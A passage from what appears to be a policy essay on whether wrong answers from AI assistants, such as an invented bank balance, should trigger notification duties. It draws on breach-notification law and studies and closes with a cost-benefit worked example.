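| Form 8-K, Item 4.02 | If it enters the accounts | Yes | Yes | If it enters the accounts | If it enters the accounts | A material error in published accounts |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | A high-risk system and serious harm |
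| State frontier AI laws | No | No | No | No | No | A frontier developer and one of the four categories |

The altered ledger is the most widely covered case, and the laws on breaches and cyber incidents mostly handle it well. The further the cause is from a person tampering with a record, the less clear it is that those laws apply. Article 73, by contrast, covers malfunctions of the AI system but not a working assistant that accurately repeats a false ledger. Only the two correction duties, Article 19 and Item 4.02, apply whatever the cause, and both take effect only once an organisation accepts that something it gave out was wrong.

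Very few of these laws would require anyone to tell the customer. The GDPR does when a breach puts her at high risk, and DORA does when a major incident affects her financial interests. If the model simply invented her balance, the bank would probably not have to tell her under any of these laws, even after it found the mistake in its own logs.

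## Whether AI integrity incidents should trigger notification

The purpose of notification determines whether the law should make the bank tell its customer that her balance of £1,240 was false. *Optimizing Breach Notification* (Verstraete and Zarsky, 2021) distinguishes four purposes: deterring lax security, letting victims limit the harm, informing regulators and experts, and respecting people's autonomy.

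Each purpose of notification calls for a different law. Notices meant to deter must name the company and be widely publicized, but they can come late. Notices meant to limit harm must reach people quickly and directly with practical advice, but the law can allow exceptions where the risk is low. Regulators need technical detail, including about near misses, and can get it from anonymous reports. Respect for autonomy may call for an apology, which has to come from a named company that accepts responsibility. These purposes also conflict, because the more a notice damages a company, the more reason the company has to conclude that the law doesn't require one.

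### Which purposes carry over to wrong answers

Of the arguments for breach notification, limiting harm applies best to AI integrity incidents. Verstraete and Zarsky doubt that most breach notices help much, because precautions such as freezing a credit report are sensible for everyone at all times, and some harms, such as discrimination, have no easy remedy. They make an exception for stolen passwords, which an informed user can quickly change. A false balance is even easier to fix, since the notice can give the correct figure of £240. A notice that arrives before the customer sends her landlord £900 prevents the failed payment.

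The goal of informing regulators and experts also applies to AI integrity incidents, because many companies use the same models and software, so one company's report could warn the others. The legal scholar Derek Bambauer, whom Verstraete and Zarsky cite, argues that compulsory reports add little because cyberattacks often exploit known weaknesses that already have fixes. That objection is weaker for AI systems, whose faults can surprise even the engineers who built them, as Anthropic's compiler fault did. Verstraete and Zarsky themselves favour compulsory reports, because when a company shares what it has learned, the benefits go mostly to others.

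Deterrence is less certain. Verstraete and Zarsky point out that a breach is partly bad luck, so a customer who leaves after one may move to a company that is just as likely to have the next. One wrong answer is an even poorer guide to quality because every language model gives some, so a published error rate would be more useful to customers.

For integrity incidents, the argument from autonomy should be based on the choices people make using false information. Verstraete and Zarsky base it on people's control over their personal data, and consider it weaker when a company has only deleted data or lost access to it. Their version gives a bank little reason to notify a customer about a false balance, because she has lost no control over her data. But she relied on that balance when she chose to pay her rent, and the bank, which now knows it was wrong, can let her reconsider by telling her.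 This argument is strong for decisions about money or health and weak for a mistake about the plot of a film.

### What breach notification has achieved

All 50 US states adopted breach notification laws between 2003 and 2018, and the different dates let researchers compare states that had a law with states that didn't. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates this method, called difference-in-differences, with Colorado, which had adopted a law, and New Mexico, which hadn't. From 2006 to 2007, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. Subtracting New Mexico's change (+4.5) from Colorado's (−3.5) gives an estimated effect of −8 reports per 100,000 people. The method assumes that without the law, both states would have followed the same trend.

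Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made the first well-known estimate, using several years of reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to Kesari, they found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1%.

Kesari extended the data to 2020 and estimated the effects of individual provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari compared it with a weighted average of other states that had closely matched its earlier identity theft reports.

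| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit bureaus | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief can unlock it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

These estimates are fragile. Kesari's summary gives no margins of error, and the comparison states were the weakest match in the estimate for the time limit. Many victims never report identity theft, so a change in reports may not reflect a change in crime. Kesari also notes that an earlier analysis by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, found opposite effects for time limits, encrypted data and the low-risk exemption. But both analyses found less identity theft where companies had to tell a regulator, which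 is the most useful result for designing a new notification duty.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used difference-in-differences on data from 2005 to 2019. It found no significant change over the whole period in identity theft, the number of breaches or the number of records exposed, although identity theft fell in the years up to 2010. Breach counts are hard to interpret because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches also makes more of them visible. A separate comparison of firms before and after the laws took effect did find significantly fewer breaches.

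Deterrence should work mainly through companies' fear of losing customers, but the evidence for that is weak. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the American retailer Home Depot, from which hackers stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where customers could more easily switch.

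Over the 11 weeks from the disclosure, the estimated difference in sales was zero, but the margin of error allowed a relative fall of about 16%. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Verstraete and Zarsky also cite a RAND survey in which just over 10% of people left a company after a breach of their data. Wrong answers might drive away more customers than leaks do, since people came for accurate answers, but these studies don't test that.

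### Notice fatigue

Notices about AI integrity incidents would add to the many breach notices consumers already receive. In a survey for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 80% of 1,040 US consumers had received a breach notice in the previous 12 months, and nearly 40% had received three to five. According to NetSec.news' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*, the most common reasons for taking no action were fatigue (48%) and helplessness (46%), and 36% of those who took no action suspected the notice was a scam.

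The notices have also become less informative. In 2025, 70% of them left out how the attack happened, compared with 45% in 2023. Their number is rising again. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* attributes 280.6 million notices in the first half of 2026 to supply chain attacks, in which a breach at one company exposes the data of others. That is slightly more than the total for all breaches in 2025.

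People also overstate how often they respond. In an earlier survey by the center, which TechNewsWorld reported, 48% said they had changed the password on the affected account. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) cites lower figures from studies of real passwords. Thomas and colleagues found that 26% of warnings led to a new password. Bhagavatula and colleagues found that 33% of affected users changed their password, and only 13% did so within three months.

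Better wording helps a little. Zou and colleagues told 1,386 people about real breaches of their own accounts and varied the message. People who read about both the dangers and the steps for changing a password were about one and a half times as likely to report changing it as those who read a plain recommendation, which the researchers call a small effect. Reading a corrected balance takes less effort than changing a password, so more people might benefit from it if they open the message.

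### How a wrong answer differs from a leak

The case for notice is stronger for a wrong answer than for a stolen file, because the company can correct the answer but can't recall the file. If it repairs the assistant without telling anyone, only later customers benefit, and the one who has already read £1,240 goes on believing it. But the advantage of being able to correct an answer doesn't last long. A correction that arrives after her rent payment has bounced may help her claim back a fee, but it can't prevent the failed payment.

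Many integrity faults are never detected, and a duty to notify that begins with detection gives companies a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment can trigger a report but the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company does better by skipping them or doing them carelessly. Leaks can go unnoticed too, and Home Depot apparently learned of its breach from a journalist after several months. The remedy for both is to require some monitoring. A law could require the bank to compare a random sample of the assistant's answers with the ledger every day.

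Fabrication poses a harder problem because it is routine. If a general chatbot answered a billion questions a day and got 1% of them wrong, its provider would have to send 10 million corrections a day. The provider couldn't send most of them, because if it could recognise the false answers, it could have blocked them. A duty to report every false answer is therefore unworkable. That doesn't justify exempting fabrication altogether, because when a bad update makes an assistant invent account balances far more often than before, the provider can find the cause, work out when it began and identify the answers at risk.

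The provider may still not know whom to tell. A stolen customer file usually identifies the people affected, but the provider has no comparable record of who believed an answer and acted on it. To find out, it would have to keep and read users' conversations. Anthropic's engineers had trouble diagnosing their 2025 faults partly because privacy controls kept them from reading conversations. Verstraete and Zarsky count maintaining contact records among the costs of notification. They add that reporting only to regulators avoids this cost and lets companies keep less data.

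A provider can reduce the conflict by logging which version of the model handled each request, on which machine and for which account, without keeping the text. The log would show who might have received a wrong answer. It wouldn't show who relied on it, but people who receive a notice can judge that for themselves. The log still reveals when each person used the service, and it doesn't help the provider notify people who use a chatbot without an account. If another company has built the model into its own product, the provider can warn only that company, so the law would have to require that company to pass the warning on.

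### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could choose not to create a new duty to notify. Existing laws cover altered records, very serious harm and errors in published accounts. Breach notices have also had only modest measured benefits, which is a reason not to send millions more. But a bank customer given a false balance would still depend on the bank's goodwill to learn of the error.

A notification rule could require notice only after an unauthorised change. This option would be closest to breach-notification law. It would cover a fraudster's edit to a ledger, a planted help page and an employee's secret change to an AI assistant's instructions. It wouldn't cover a bad software update, even if the update showed a customer the same wrong balance as the fraudster's edit. It would also give companies a reason to say that they had approved an embarrassing change.

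A broader rule would require notice after any systematic fault in outputs that people rely on. A fault is systematic if an identifiable cause, such as an attack, a bug or a faulty chip, makes wrong answers clearly more common than usual. Since nobody can know what each person relied on, the law would have to name uses where reliance is reasonable, such as account balances and doses of medicine. It would also need a measured normal error rate, or a company could describe any surge in errors as ordinary fabrication.

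Finally, companies could report faults confidentially to a regulator and publish their error rates. Reports from many companies could reveal a shared cause, and the published rates would deal with routine fabrication better than individual notices can. The regulator would have to prescribe the test for measuring error rates, or each company would choose one that made its model look good. Under this rule alone, customers would not learn about the particular faults that affected them.

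In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a US system with some of these features. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an outside body and could report others voluntarily. Journalists and the public could also report incidents.

Dixon and Frase want all three channels because each has gaps. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The two main public databases of AI incidents relied on media reports and classified harms differently. Dixon and Frase therefore also recommend one standard classification and an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, like the boards that investigate transport accidents.

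The proposal's definition of an AI incident requires harm that someone can link directly to an AI system's behaviour, but it doesn't require an attacker. A rent payment that failed because an assistant invented an account balance could qualify, and the customer could report it herself if she realised that the assistant had caused the failure. However, the proposal is mainly about informing outside bodies rather than warning people like her.

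Arnold and Llerena's July 2026 proposals come closer to providing that warning. They want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, even if no harm has occurred. To keep the burden low, most reports could be periodic, and companies could combine and anonymise them. After a serious event, a company could send a simple notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem. The government would keep trade secrets confidential, but could investigate and warn the public or vulnerable companies. Arnold and Llerena focus on the most capable models and dangers such as cyberattacks, so a regulator for wrong balances would extend their idea.

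The table shows whom each new duty would inform about five events at the bank.

| Event | Notice after unauthorised change | Notice after systematic faults | Confidential reports and error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents one balance | Nobody | Nobody | The public, as part of an error rate |
| A bad update produces 20,000 false balances | Nobody | The customers affected | The regulator |
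| An employee secretly slants the assistant's advice | The customers affected | The customers affected, if much of the advice is wrong | The regulator |
| An outsider plants a false help page | The customers affected | The customers affected, if it misleads many | The regulator |
| A fault goes undetected | Nobody | Nobody | The public, if it raises the measured error rate |

### A worked case

Whether a notice is worth sending depends partly on numbers. In 2006, the Cato Institute's *Much Ado About Notification* put the expected yearly cost of identity theft to an average consumer at about $50, and argued that breach notices would save considerably less than that. A similar calculation is possible for the bad update in the table. Except for one borrowed response rate, the figures here are invented:

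- The assistant answers *N* = 2,000,000 questions about balances in a day, each from a different customer.
- A share *f* = 1% of the answers are wrong, which makes 20,000.
- A share *r* = 10% of the customers who get a wrong answer rely on it.
- A share *a* = 26% of those customers read the notice and act in time. This is the rate at which warnings led to new passwords in the work of Thomas and colleagues.
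- Each of them avoids a loss of *h* = £30, such as a fee for a failed payment.
- Each notice costs *c* = 45p. Sending it costs 5p, and reading it takes two minutes, worth 40p at £12 an hour.

The harm avoided is

*N* × *f* × *r* × *a* × *h* = 2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.26 × £30 = £15,600

If the bank knows which customers received a wrong answer, it sends 20,000 notices for £9,000. Otherwise, it has to notify all 2,000,000 customers, which costs £900,000.

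| Assumptions | Harm avoided | Cost of notices | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, notifying only affected customers | £15,600 | £9,000 | £6,600 gain |
| As above, notifying everyone | £15,600 | £900,000 | £884,400 loss |
| Notifying only affected customers, but 13% act in time | £7,800 | £9,000 | £1,200 loss |
| Notifying everyone, and every wrong answer causes a loss that a notice prevents | £600,000 | £900,000 | £300,000 loss |
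| Notifying everyone, with a loss of £3,000 instead of £30 | £1,560,000 | £900,000 | £660,000 gain |

The result depends on the bank being able to identify the affected customers. If it can, *N* and *f* cancel out, and a notice is worth sending when *r* × *a* × *h* is greater than *c*. Here that product is 78p, which is above the 45p cost. If the bank can't identify them, *f* stays in the calculation and the benefit per notice falls to 0.78p. Even if every wrong answer led to a £30 loss and every notice prevented it, notifying everyone would cost more than it saved.

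A cheaper notice, such as an app banner that takes five seconds to read, would cost each customer about 1.7p of time, or £33,000 in all, which is still about twice the harm avoided. With ordinary notices, telling everyone is worthwhile only if the average loss exceeds about £1,730. A wrong dose of medicine could easily do that much harm, but a wrong balance usually wouldn't.

When notices go only to affected customers, speed matters most. The gain disappears if fewer than 15% of those who relied on the answer act in time, and the share who changed a password within three months, 13%, is below that threshold. If a bank takes weeks to write, the notice isn't worth sending for the purpose of preventing losses. The calculation leaves out any benefit from deterrence, from informing regulators or from respecting the customer's choices, as well as the chance that one more notice makes people ignore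 the next.

Because *N* cancels out, the same reasoning applies to a single invented balance. If the bank discovers one, it should correct it, but paying staff to search for isolated errors might cost more than the errors do. A duty to correct known mistakes about money is therefore reasonable, even for fabrication, but it shouldn't extend to finding every mistake.

To be able to notify the 20,000 affected customers, the bank must keep records about all 2,000,000, so the £6,600 gain comes to a third of a penny for each customer recorded. A bank already has to know its customers and record their transactions, so logging which software answered them adds little to what it holds. For a chatbot that people use anonymously for many purposes, the same log could harm users' privacy more than the notices would help them. Mandatory notice after systematic faults therefore suits banks and similar services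 best. For anonymous chatbots, confidential reports and published error rates are a better default, with a public warning when a fault could do serious harm.
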